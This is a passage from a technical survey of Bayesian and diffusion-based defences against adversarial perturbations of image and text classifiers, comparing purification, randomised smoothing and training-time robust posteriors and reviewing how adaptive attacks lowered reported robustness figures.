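The reliability of the accuracy figures depends on whether the attacks took the defence into account. Arce and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, but don't say whether PGD followed the gradient of the whole weighted sum or only that of the underlying network. Because the weights change smoothly with x', an attacker who knows the defence can follow its gradient and push the weights towards candidates with the wrong label. If PGD followed only the network's gradient, 0.77 and 0.81 measure resistance to an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. Arce and colleagues also don't say which attack distribution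 the two versions used.

The defence is also slow. With five parameter draws and 100 candidates, the online version took 2,470 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the undefended network. If the time grew in proportion to the number of candidates, using all 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 25 minutes per image. On the small numerical datasets, the online version took about 3.4 milliseconds per prediction, around five times the usual time, which many applications could tolerate.

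Some of the computation for images looks avoidable, because a simulated gradient attack starts from a training image and doesn't depend on the input the defender receives. If the attack has fixed settings and ends with Gaussian noise, the defender could run it once from each candidate, store the endpoints, and then measure only 500 distances for each new image. That would make the weighted sum much faster to compute, but it wouldn't bring the candidates closer to the true original.

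### Learning the posterior from simulations

Neural posterior estimation replaces the search with a trained network. Before any input arrives, the defender draws clean inputs x, simulates an attack on each to get x', and trains a network q_φ(x|x') on the pairs. The network takes the attacked input and returns a probability distribution over originals. The training objective, as *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) gives it for a general unknown, becomes in the present notation

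minimise over φ the average of −log q_φ(x|x'), with x drawn from p(x) and x' from p(x'|x)

For a fixed x', the originals paired with it in the simulations follow p(x|x'). The average of −log q over them equals the entropy of p(x|x') plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(x|x') to q, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The network does not affect the entropy, so training can lower the average only by reducing the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q_φ(x|x') = p(x|x'). A flexible enough network trained on enough simulations therefore learns the posterior for every x' at once. The defender never evaluates p(x'|x) or sets a tolerance, and can give the network the whole input instead of hand-picked summaries.

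Once trained, the network needs a single pass for each new input. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* calls such methods amortised, because they reuse one large calculation for every later observation, and mentions real-time inference as a reason to use them. The defender can draw originals from q_φ(x|x') and average the classifier's predictions over them.

Neural likelihood estimation learns the opposite distribution, q_φ(x'|x), from the same simulated pairs. With it, she can evaluate, at least approximately, the probabilities of an attack that she could otherwise only simulate, and she could put them straight into the weighted sums of Arce and colleagues. It would also let her change her model of clean data without simulating any new attacks. However, it requires more computation for each input. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) notes that only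 neural posterior estimation avoids a further round of sampling after training.

Neural posterior estimation still appears to be only a proposal for attacked inputs. In 2025 Arce and colleagues called a sequential form of it promising but left it outside the scope of their paper. The sequential form concentrates its simulations around one observation, so it would suit a single important decision better than a stream of mail. The amortised form is already useful for problems like the one in the data-borrowing paper, where analysts combine a main dataset with an outside one and have to repeat the calculation whenever the cohorts change.

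Turning those uses into a working defence raises two difficulties. The first is that a posterior over 784 pixels is much harder to learn than one over a handful of scientific parameters. A defender who wants only the label might do better to train a network to predict y directly from simulated attacks, as training-time defences do. But if she learns the originals, she can inspect the reconstructions and replace the classifier later without starting again.

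The other difficulty is an attacker whom the simulations didn't include. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, note that neural posterior estimation is vulnerable when observations depart from the training distribution. In science such departures are usually accidental, but an attacker can search for them, and the posterior network gives him another set of gradients to exploit. The defender also loses a warning sign that rejection sampling provides, which is that hardly any draws pass, because a trained network returns a posterior for any input and may be confident about it.

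Statisticians have proposed remedies for mismatches between simulated and real data that arise without an attacker. Khoo and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and adjust the summary of the new observation before passing it to the network. They look for a summary whose predicted data lie close to the observed data, using a distance that a few extreme values can't distort much. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) learns an explicit model of the gap between simulation and reality, alongside the posterior. This method needs several unlabelled observations. A defender might have those during a sustained campaign, when many inputs come from the same attacker, but not for the first attack of a new kind.

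## Recovering clean inputs with generative models

Arce and colleagues computed weighted sums over a hundred stored digits, none of which was likely to be close to the true original. A generative model learns the distribution of clean data, so it can produce closer candidates. Purification uses such a model to replace the observed input x' with a reconstruction, x̂, and passes x̂ to an ordinary classifier.

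Arce and colleagues describe most purification methods as non-Bayesian counterparts of their prediction-time defence. These methods put all the probability on one reconstruction, x̂, instead of averaging over the posterior p(x|x'), so the prediction is p(y|x̂).

### Early purifiers

PixelDefend (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used a model that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. The defence went through the received image x' in order and moved each pixel to its most probable value within a fixed distance. Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic image G(z). It searched for the z that minimised ‖G(z) − x'‖², and the classifier then labelled G(z).

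Each method assumes a simple attack distribution, although neither was presented that way. PixelDefend searches for the most probable clean image, assuming that every change within the limit is equally likely. Defense-GAN's reconstruction is the most likely original if the attack is Gaussian noise and all the generator's images are equally common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner soon defeated PixelDefend, and partly defeated Defense-GAN, with attacks adapted to each defence.

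*NADD* (2026) lists energy-based models and then diffusion models as the later choices of generative model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier. DiffPure assumes nothing about the form of the attack or the classifier, so a defender can put it in front of an existing model.

### Diffusion purification step by step

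A diffusion model learns only from clean images. It is a network trained to predict Gaussian noise added to these images at many strengths. The defender can use its predictions to calculate the score, ∇ log p_σ(z), where p_σ is the distribution of clean images with added noise of standard deviation σ. The score gives the direction in which to change a noisy image z to make it more typical.

To purify an image, she does the following:

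1. Add Gaussian noise to the received image: z = x' + σε, with ε ~ N(0, I).
2. Run the learned reversal. Starting from z, take many small steps, each of which follows the score and adds a little fresh noise, while the overall noise level falls to zero. The result is x̂.
3. Classify x̂.

(Most diffusion models also shrink the image slightly as they add noise. The formulas here divide that factor out.)

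The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes so that the reversal can rebuild a natural image from what remains. If σ is too small, the attacker's changes survive, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that accuracy on clean images falls steadily as σ increases, because the noise removes details that identify the object. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports the best accuracy under attack at a moderate noise level.

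Even a moderate level of noise masks an attack less than it seems to, because noise has no preferred direction. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values change by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that uses the whole limit moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 typically moves it by only about 0.2 in the attack's direction.

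### The posterior it samples

If the learned score is exact, the reversal draws x̂ from

p(x̂|z) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−‖z − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

This is Bayes' rule. The diffusion model supplies p(x̂), and the second factor is the probability that Gaussian noise would turn x̂ into z. The defender has therefore still chosen an attack distribution, but it describes random noise that doesn't depend on the classifier or the attacker's goals.

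*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) gives the equivalent formula with the received image x' in place of z. That version is correct if the defender adds no noise and starts the reversal from x', treating the attack as the noise. DiffPure adds its own noise first, which spreads its reconstructions more widely.

The difference is easy to see when an input is a single number. Suppose that clean inputs follow a standard normal distribution and that the defender assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. She observes 0.5. The noisy inputs have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the score at 0.5 is −0.5 / 1.25 = −0.4. A standard result called Tweedie's formula then gives the average of the possible originals:

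0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.4

The posterior variance is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. If she adds noise of the same size before starting the reversal, the mean stays 0.4, but the variance rises to 0.2 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.36.

Now suppose that the attacker always adds 0.5. The original was then 0, with certainty, and the Gaussian posterior gives only about a 12% chance to values within 0.1 of it. To see what this does to a prediction, let the true label depend on whether the original exceeds 0.2:

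| Assumption about the attack | Originals behind an observed 0.5 | Probability that the original exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, reversal from x' | mean 0.4, variance 0.2 | 67% |
| Gaussian noise, with DiffPure's extra noise | mean 0.4, variance 0.36 | 63% |
| Always adds 0.5 | exactly 0 | 0% |
| Adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability | 0 (62%) or 1 (38%) | 38% |

The last row has a mean of 0.38, almost the same as the Gaussian rows, but its most likely label is different. A defender who knew only the size of the attack, not its direction, would still do better with that knowledge than with a noise model.

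The one advantage of DiffPure's extra noise is that reconstructions of unattacked inputs follow the clean distribution exactly, because their total variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1. Reversing directly from x' would give a variance of 0.84, so the reconstructions would vary slightly less than clean inputs.

### One reconstruction or many

A purifier that returned only the posterior mean would give 0.4 in this example, and the classifier would be certain that the original exceeds 0.2. Averaging the classifier's output over the posterior instead gives a 67% probability that it does. Both results favour the wrong label, but a defender who refers doubtful cases to a person would see from the 67% that this case is doubtful.

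DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues designed it, returns one random draw, so an image's predicted label can change between runs. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues purified each of 512 unattacked CIFAR-10 images ten times. On average, 91.0% of the purified copies got the right label, but only 76.6% of the images got it all ten times. If every image had the same 9% chance of an error on each run, only about 39% would get the right label all ten times. The errors must therefore fall mostly on a minority of difficult images, some of which get the right label on some runs and the wrong one on others.

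An attacker who can retry is more likely to succeed by luck. If each attempt to get past a login check succeeds with probability 5%, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The defender can counter this by purifying the image many times and combining the results. *DensePure* runs the reversal repeatedly with different random numbers and takes a majority vote among the labels, and Kassis and colleagues recommend a vote for DiffPure too. Voting or averaging requires one full purification per copy, which makes an already slow method slower. According to the conclusion of *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, even a single purification is too slow for real-time use.

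More copies reduce only the luck. In the one-dimensional example, they bring the defender closer and closer to 63% for the wrong label.

### Purifiers guided by the classifier

DiffPure does not use the classifier. Other purifiers steer the reverse diffusion process. GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, pulls the reconstruction towards the received image to preserve its content. According to Arce and colleagues, ATOP, a method by Lin and co-authors, uses the classifier's gradients to steer towards images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

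Bayes' rule allows the classifier a role, but a narrower one. The posterior is

p(x|x', θ) ∝ p(x'|x, θ) p(x)

and the classifier's parameters θ appear only in the attack distribution, because the attacker may have used them to choose his changes. Steering towards confident predictions adds a factor that isn't in the formula. It may help if clean images usually get confident labels. However, an attacked image often gets a confident label too, and in that case the guidance can hold the reconstruction close to the error. An unguided purifier avoids this risk and works with any classifier, but it also discards what the classifier's gradient could reveal about the direction of the attack.

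### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a special case of the central rule. It uses Gaussian noise as the attack distribution, a single best estimate of θ, and a flat prior, which treats every possible input as equally common. Gaussian noise is as likely to turn x into x' as x' into x, so the possible originals can be sampled by adding the same noise to x'. In the standard form, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the classifier labels each noisy copy and the method returns the most common label.

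A flat prior describes images poorly, since it treats an image of static as being just as likely as a photograph. In the one-dimensional example, it moves the posterior mean from 0.4 back to 0.5, so the input is not corrected. But the defender gains a guarantee, or certificate.

Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and suppose that someone moves the image by δ. The copies now centre on a different point. The share can fall furthest if the region with the winning label is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the new share is

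Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. This stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The argument does not depend on how the attacker chose δ, so it holds against an attacker who knows the whole system, and it requires no model of the attacker's aims.

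The defender can only estimate p_A by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, and a large radius requires many samples. The table shows the best possible case, in which every copy gets the same label, for σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies | p_A is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |

An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 can move it by 1.74, outside all three. The certificate doesn't cover such an attack, which may or may not succeed. It also guarantees only that the defended model gives the received image and the clean original the same label if the original lies within the radius, and that label can be wrong. Kassis and colleagues add that some changes too large for the certificate are still invisible to a person, and that thousands of samples per input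 are too many for most uses.

Ordinary classifiers label noisy images poorly, which keeps p_A low, but denoising the images first raises it. The proof works for any function that labels the noisy copies, so the defender can treat a diffusion model followed by a classifier as the base classifier and keep the guarantee. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this with existing models and one denoising step per copy. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for changes of length up to 0.5. The diffusion model reintroduces knowledge of clean images, and errors in that knowledge shrink the certified radius but don't invalidate the certificate.

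### Comparing how well each class explains the image

A generative model can also be the classifier, as naive Bayes is in ACRA. The defender compares how likely the image is under each class, p(x'|y), weighted by how common the class is.

Schott and colleagues (2018) trained a separate generative model for each of the ten MNIST digits. Given an image, the method searches each model for the version of its digit that best matches the image, then compares how well the ten matches explain it. To make this classifier label a 2 as a 7, an attacker has to change the image until the 7 model explains it better than the 2 model does, and the changed image often starts to look like a 7 to people too.

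*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses one diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input. The method adds noise to the image and measures how well the model predicts that noise when given each class label in turn. A low prediction error corresponds to a high lower bound on log p(x'|y), so the method chooses the class with the lowest average error. The paper reports about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255. The method needs many noise predictions for every class, which is practical with ten classes but takes a lot of computation with 1,000.

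Both methods apply a clean-data model to an image that may not be clean. The full calculation would sum over the possible originals, as ACRA does for spam. Without the attack distribution, comparing classes can give the wrong answer when a small change makes the true class look improbable. This problem is worse in high dimensions. If the log-likelihood of each of 3,072 values is only 0.01 higher under one class, the total difference is about 31, a likelihood ratio of more than 10¹³.

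Chen and colleagues add a purification step that first moves the image towards higher likelihood. Wang and colleagues tested this step in front of an ordinary classifier, and accuracy under attack fell to 16% on average over ten purifications. The test left out the diffusion classifier, so it is evidence only against the purifier used by itself.

### Attacking a random defence

Researchers test a defence by attacking it with full knowledge of how it works. For a purifier, this means calculating the gradient of the loss through the purifier and the classifier together. Because the purifier is random, an attacker who calculates the gradient for one draw of the noise may find a change to the input that fools the classifier on that draw but not on the next.

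The quantity he wants to raise is the average loss over all draws. He can estimate its gradient from N purifications φ₁, …, φ_N of the same image, where f is the classifier:

(1/N) Σ ∇ loss(f(φᵢ(x')), y)

Averaging gradients over random draws is usually called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It has a large effect because the most common form of PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. In a hypothetical example where a pixel's true average gradient is 1 and the random error in a single draw has a standard deviation of 5, one draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 20 draws 81%, and an average of 128 draws 99%. If a tester uses too few draws, the attack often changes pixels in the wrong direction, and the defence looks stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) connects this with gradient masking, in which a defence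 resists gradient attacks only because its gradients are uninformative.

The gradient itself is also hard to obtain, because dozens of reversal steps use more memory than most machines have. Testers have used several shortcuts:

- Treat the purifier as though it left the image unchanged, and use the gradient at its output. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works for simple filters and JPEG compression, which change little, and poorly for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably.
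- Solve a second equation backwards through the reversal, called the adjoint method. Nie and colleagues did this. It is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.
- Use a reversal with fewer steps, whose gradient fits in memory. Lee and Kim proposed this.
- Store the intermediate images and recalculate the rest when needed, which gives the full gradient at the cost of time.

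### How the claimed robustness fell

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure and GDMP with 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 draws at each step. Switching from the first shortcut to the shortened reversal lowered GDMP's accuracy under attack from 75.6% to 24.1%. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8%. They also found that AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that had become the usual test for adversarial training, was weaker than PGD here, leaving DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy. Against attacks bounded by total length, at 0.5, the choice mattered much less (81.7% and 79.5%). *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient and obtained 45.8%, close to Lee and Kim's result.

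Wang and colleagues questioned averaging gradients equally across purifications. Some purifications of an image share a weakness and others don't, so their gradients can point in different directions and partly cancel. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. They also counted the attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to an error, to represent an attacker who resubmits the same image.

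Kassis and colleagues replied that the plain average works well if the gradients are correct, and found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. In others, the gradient left out the guidance term, even for purifiers in which guidance was the only link between the received image and the result. After correcting these faults, they retested DiffPure under both the strict rule and a majority vote.

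| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | Source | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint gradient, one purification | Lee and Kim | 74.4% |
| Shortened reversal, one purification | Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
| Selective average, mean of ten purifications | Wang and colleagues | 42.5% |
| Selective average, all ten must be right | Wang and colleagues | 22.7% |
| Corrected plain average, all ten must be right | Kassis and colleagues | 17.2% |
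| Corrected plain average, majority of ten | Kassis and colleagues | 39.5% |

The classifiers and test images differ somewhat between rows, so small gaps mean little. Much of the fall in the lower half comes from the strict rule, which is right only where the attacker can retry and needs to succeed once. For a defender who takes a vote, the relevant figure is 39.5%. An undefended network scores close to zero under these attacks, so the purifier still gives some protection.

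The dispute about averaging isn't quite settled. When Kassis and colleagues ran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.2% under the strict rule, compared with 17.2% for the plain average. They attribute such gaps to random variation, but this one is 18 of 256 images, which is rather large for chance. Under a majority vote the two attacks were almost equal, and on GDMP the plain average was clearly stronger (16.8%, compared with 25.4% for DiffHammer).

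The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which builds the image from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.7%. When the attack included the guidance gradient, accuracy fell to 2.7% if all 128 purified images had to be classified correctly, and to 25.8% with a majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack for the majority vote. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, and the purifier's noise masks much of that change. Their low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, and limits the change by a measure of visible difference instead of a fixed amount per pixel. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 with 128 votes, and to zero on ImageNet with fewer votes. The reversal is unlikely to remove these smooth changes, because Gaussian noise very rarely produces them and clean images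 often contain smooth variations of colour and light.

### Why the reconstructions miss the original

The posterior formula assumes an exact score, but in practice a neural network estimates it. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack through the purifier can change this network's outputs by altering its inputs, not its weights, and so push the reversal towards images that the classifier misclassifies. The proof doesn't show how far an attacker can push it, so the case against purification rests mainly on the experiments.

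*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who also knows the random draws. The purifiers showed little ability to remove the perturbation, and the paper concludes that their robustness comes mostly from randomness, which makes effective attack directions hard to find. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers responded to small changes and reached a related conclusion. The purifiers mostly smoothed perturbations into consistent directions and seldom restored the original response.

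These findings make it less plausible that purification recovers the clean input. A classifier can still label a smoothed image correctly, so the defence may be useful, but the defender shouldn't treat x̂ as a sample from the true p(x|x').

Purification can weaken other defences. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network with 60.0% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 53.7% on average over ten purifications, and to 35.6% when all ten purified versions of an input had to be classified correctly. They suggest co-ordinating the two methods more closely, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations.

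### Adding a model of the attack

If the trouble is partly that Gaussian noise describes attackers badly, the defender can replace it. *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, which Wesego and Rooshenas presented in 2025, combines a diffusion model of clean images with a likelihood for adversarial perturbations. The method, AAOpt, looks for the image x that minimises

−log p(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − x')

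where p_pert is a distribution learned from generated attacks. With λ = 1 this would be the most probable original under Bayes' rule. In the one-dimensional example, a p_pert that had learned that the attacker adds 0.5 would lead back to 0. As written, the attack term depends only on the difference between the two images, so it can't express how a gradient attack varies with the original.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, improve the model of clean images. At each step they denoise the current image at a high and a low noise level, obtaining a coarse version u_c and a fine version u_f, and move the image towards

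u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

The coarse version contains less of the attack than the fine version, but also less detail. With γ = 1.5, the method goes past the fine version, and accuracy under attack was higher than with γ = 1. Adding a third version, at a noise level between the two, gave similar results. The basic form of TARO has no attack term and uses the received image only as its starting point, but TARO can also use AAOpt's attack term.

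| CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack | PGD, simplified gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.3% | not given | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.3% | 71.1% | not given |
| TARO with AAOpt's attack term | 86.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% |

(The DiffPure entry in the last column is for a version with a newer diffusion model.)

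With the full gradient, the attack term improves TARO by 16 percentage points, a gain that does not appear in the first column. This is some of the best evidence so far that a purifier benefits from a learned attack distribution, and it includes a low-frequency attack that completely defeats DiffPure.

There are reasons for caution about these results. The PGD test ran for 20 steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200, and its gradient passed through a one-step approximation of the purifier. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that omitting part of the gradient can severely inflate the results for this type of defence. The full-gradient test covered 128 images and the low-frequency test 64. It also used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against random purifiers. Outside attackers found the faults in DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion, but the new methods have not yet been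 tested in this way. AAOpt's attack term also depends on the attacks used to train it.

Simple transformations remain much easier to defeat. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. On 60 web-shop pages, JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did.

### Text

Most of this work concerns images, although researchers have also applied diffusion purifiers to audio and three-dimensional shapes. Text needs a different kind of corruption, because adding Gaussian noise to a word doesn't produce another word. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Li, Song and Qiu hide some words at random instead of adding noise, let a language model fill the gaps, and combine the classifier's predictions over several reconstructions. The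 language model takes the place of p(x).

This works well against attacks that swap words for synonyms, since the language model will often put back a more common word. It works less well against the spammer who adds "meeting", because filling a gap replaces a word rather than deleting it. Every reconstruction therefore contains a word that was never in the original message.

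## Training on simulated attacks to avoid inference at prediction time

Prediction-time defences sample possible originals for every input that arrives, which requires inverting a model of the attacker. The defender can instead simulate attacks during training. For this she needs only a program that behaves like the attacker and clean examples, and her training set already contains thousands of those with labels. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* gives this difference as its reason for moving the work into training when the inputs are images.

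The defender still has to decide how the altered input enters the probability model.

### The robust posterior

Arce and colleagues attach an unobserved attacked version x'ᵢ to each training example (xᵢ, yᵢ), and treat the label as though x'ᵢ had produced it. Taken literally this is false, since a 2 was a 2 before anyone touched it. But it makes the parameters θ account for labels on the basis of attacked inputs, which is what the network has to do once it is in use. The probability of a training label becomes an average over the attacks that might hit the example:

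p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) = ∫ p(yᵢ|x', θ) p(x'|xᵢ, θ) dx'

Multiplying these averages over the N examples and including the prior gives what Arce and colleagues call the robust posterior:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ ∫ p(yᵢ|x', θ) p(x'|xᵢ, θ) dx'

The model of clean inputs has its own parameters. If their prior is independent of the prior on θ, they form a separate factor that the defender can ignore. She therefore needs no generative model, and she can discard the training data after training. When an input arrives, she averages p(y|x', θ) over the robust posterior, just as she would average over the ordinary posterior in a Bayesian model without a defence.

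An earlier paper, *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), replaced the usual likelihood of a Bayesian neural network with a "robust likelihood", built from an adversarial version of the classification loss. This doubled the largest radius within which the method could certify the network's predictions. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) then pointed out that simply training Bayesian networks on altered data no longer approximates the posterior of the original model, and called for a more principled approach. Arce and colleagues respond by explicitly changing the model, so that there is a well-defined posterior to approximate.

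### The variational objective and the Jensen bound

The integrals have no exact solution, so Arce and colleagues use variational inference. They choose a family of simple distributions q_ψ(θ), here an independent Gaussian for every weight in the network, and adjust ψ to maximise

L(ψ) = E_q [ Σ log E(p(yᵢ|x'ᵢ, θ)) ] − KL(q_ψ(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The inner E averages over simulated attacks on example i. The first term is high when models with parameters drawn from q label attacked examples correctly, and the Kullback–Leibler term keeps q close to the prior.

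The logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate. If the defender averages over a few simulated attacks and then takes the logarithm, her estimate is biased as well as noisy. Jensen's inequality offers a way out, because the log of a mean is never smaller than the mean of the logs. Moving the logarithm inside the average gives a lower bound on the objective:

L̃(ψ) = E_q [ Σ E(log p(yᵢ|x'ᵢ, θ)) ] − KL(q_ψ(θ) ‖ p(θ))

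In each training step, the defender draws θ from q, simulates one attack on each example in the batch, and updates ψ to raise the log probability of the correct labels.

The bound can be far from the original objective. Suppose two attacks on an image are equally likely, and the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The original objective is the log of the mean, log 0.5 = −0.69, while the bound is the mean of the logs, (−0.11 − 2.30)/2 = −1.20. A network that gave the true label a probability of 0.5 under both attacks would have the same original objective, but its bound would be higher, at −0.69, because neither attack reduces the probability to 0.1.

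The same difference appears in the gradients. Arce and colleagues describe an estimator for the original objective that simulates several attacks on each example and weights each attack by the probability that the network gives the true label. In the example, the weights would be 90% and 10%, so training would concentrate on the attack that the network already withstands, whereas the bound weights both attacks equally.

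For a defender the bound may even be the better objective. Take the two-word spam filter with unlimited training mail, and simulate a spammer who adds the harmless word to half of the spam that has only the spam word. Then choose the two spam probabilities that maximise each objective:

| Method | Spam probability, spam word only | Spam probability, both words |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the originals and applying Bayes' rule | 80% | 70% |
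| Training on the mean of the logs | 80% | 70% |
| Training on the log of the mean | 81% | 68% |

The mean of the logs is the ordinary training loss applied to pairs of an attacked input and its label. A flexible enough model minimises it by predicting the actual share of spam among messages that arrive in each form. The log of the mean gives a slightly different answer because it relies on the false assumption that x' produced the label. The filter can then reduce its loss on a spam message by assigning a high spam probability to either version of it.

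### Adversarial training as a limiting case

Arce and colleagues recover adversarial training from the robust posterior by removing its uncertainty. The defender first puts all the attack probability on the perturbation within distance ε that causes the highest loss. Each integral then reduces to a single term, p(yᵢ|x*ᵢ, θ), where x*ᵢ is the worst case for example i. Next, she replaces the posterior over θ with its highest point. With a flat prior and the loss defined as −log p(y|x, θ), finding that point means minimising the total worst-case loss over the training examples, which is standard adversarial training. Jensen's inequality introduces no error in this limit, because there is only one attack to average over.

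The derivation shows that adversarial training assumes an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation and a defender who is certain about θ. It doesn't show that relaxing either assumption will improve accuracy. Arce and colleagues add that a particular prior yields adversarial logit pairing, a variant that penalises differences between a network's raw scores for clean and attacked versions of an image. That prior contains the training examples, so it isn't a prior in the usual sense of a belief held before seeing the data.

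### How the predictions differ from prediction-time inference

Arce and colleagues prove with a one-dimensional example that training-time and prediction-time defences differ. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σₓ². The attack scales the input and adds noise, giving x' = (1 + ε)x + ν, where ν has variance σ_δ². The label is y = θx plus noise of variance σ_y², and θ has a normal prior.

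A prediction-time defender first estimates x. Its posterior mean is λx', where

λ = (1 + ε)σₓ² / ((1 + ε)²σₓ² + σ_δ²)

and its posterior variance is some constant τ². If clean training data give θ a mean μ and variance v, her prediction has

mean = λx'μ  and  variance = σ_y² + λ²x'²v + τ²(μ² + v)

A training-time defender applies θ to x' directly. Her prediction has mean x'm and variance σ_y² + x'²w, where m and w are the mean and variance of θ under the robust posterior. At x' = 0 this variance is σ_y², while the prediction-time variance is larger by τ²(μ² + v). The two predictions can therefore agree only if τ² = 0, which requires an attack that the defender can undo exactly.

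Numbers show who gains from the difference. Let clean inputs have variance 1, let the attack add noise with standard deviation 0.5 and no stretching, and suppose the true θ is 1 and the labels have noise of variance 0.25. With unlimited training data, an observed input of 0.5 leads to these predictions:

| Defence | Predicted y | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-time | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Training-time, log of the mean | 0.45 | 0.25 |
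| Training-time, mean of the logs | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The prediction-time answer is correct because every part of its model matches how the data were generated. The Jensen bound again gives the right central value, and the original objective does not. Both training-time versions are overconfident because they fix the label noise at its level for clean data, which leaves out the uncertainty about x. If the defender also estimated the noise from simulated attacks, the version based on the bound would reach the correct variance of 0.45. A classifier has no separate noise setting, so a flexible one should be less overconfident.

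### A loss with four terms

Five years before the robust posterior, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* had proposed a training-time defence with a different justification. For each clean example x, it simulates an attacked version x' and maximises

log p(y|x, θ) + log p(y|x', θ) − |f(x) − f(x')| − |log p(x|θ) − log p(x'|θ)|

Here f(x) is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into label probabilities. The first two terms reward correct labels on the clean and attacked versions of the input. The third pulls the two sets of logits together, as adversarial logit pairing does, and the fourth does the same for the probability densities of the two versions.

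A classifier doesn't normally supply a density for its inputs. The paper gets one by treating the logits as the joint distribution of input and label, p(x, y|θ) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z(θ). Summing over labels gives

log p(x|θ) = log Σ exp(f(x)[c]) − log Z(θ), summed over the labels c

The constant Z(θ) is intractable, but it cancels in the difference between the log densities of x and x'. The formula implies that this difference can't exceed the largest gap between corresponding logits. If the third term is small for every label, the fourth must be small too, so it mostly strengthens a condition that the third already imposes.

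The paper then argues that, once training has made p(x|θ) and p(x'|θ) roughly equal, Bayes' rule implies p(x|x') ≈ p(x'|x). Written out, the rule is

p(x|x') = p(x'|x) p(x) / p_att(x')

where p_att(x') is the density of x' among the inputs that arrive after the attacker has acted. Training compares the density that the network gives to x with the density that it gives to x', and neither of these is p_att(x'). The step works only if x' is also as common in attacked data as in clean data.

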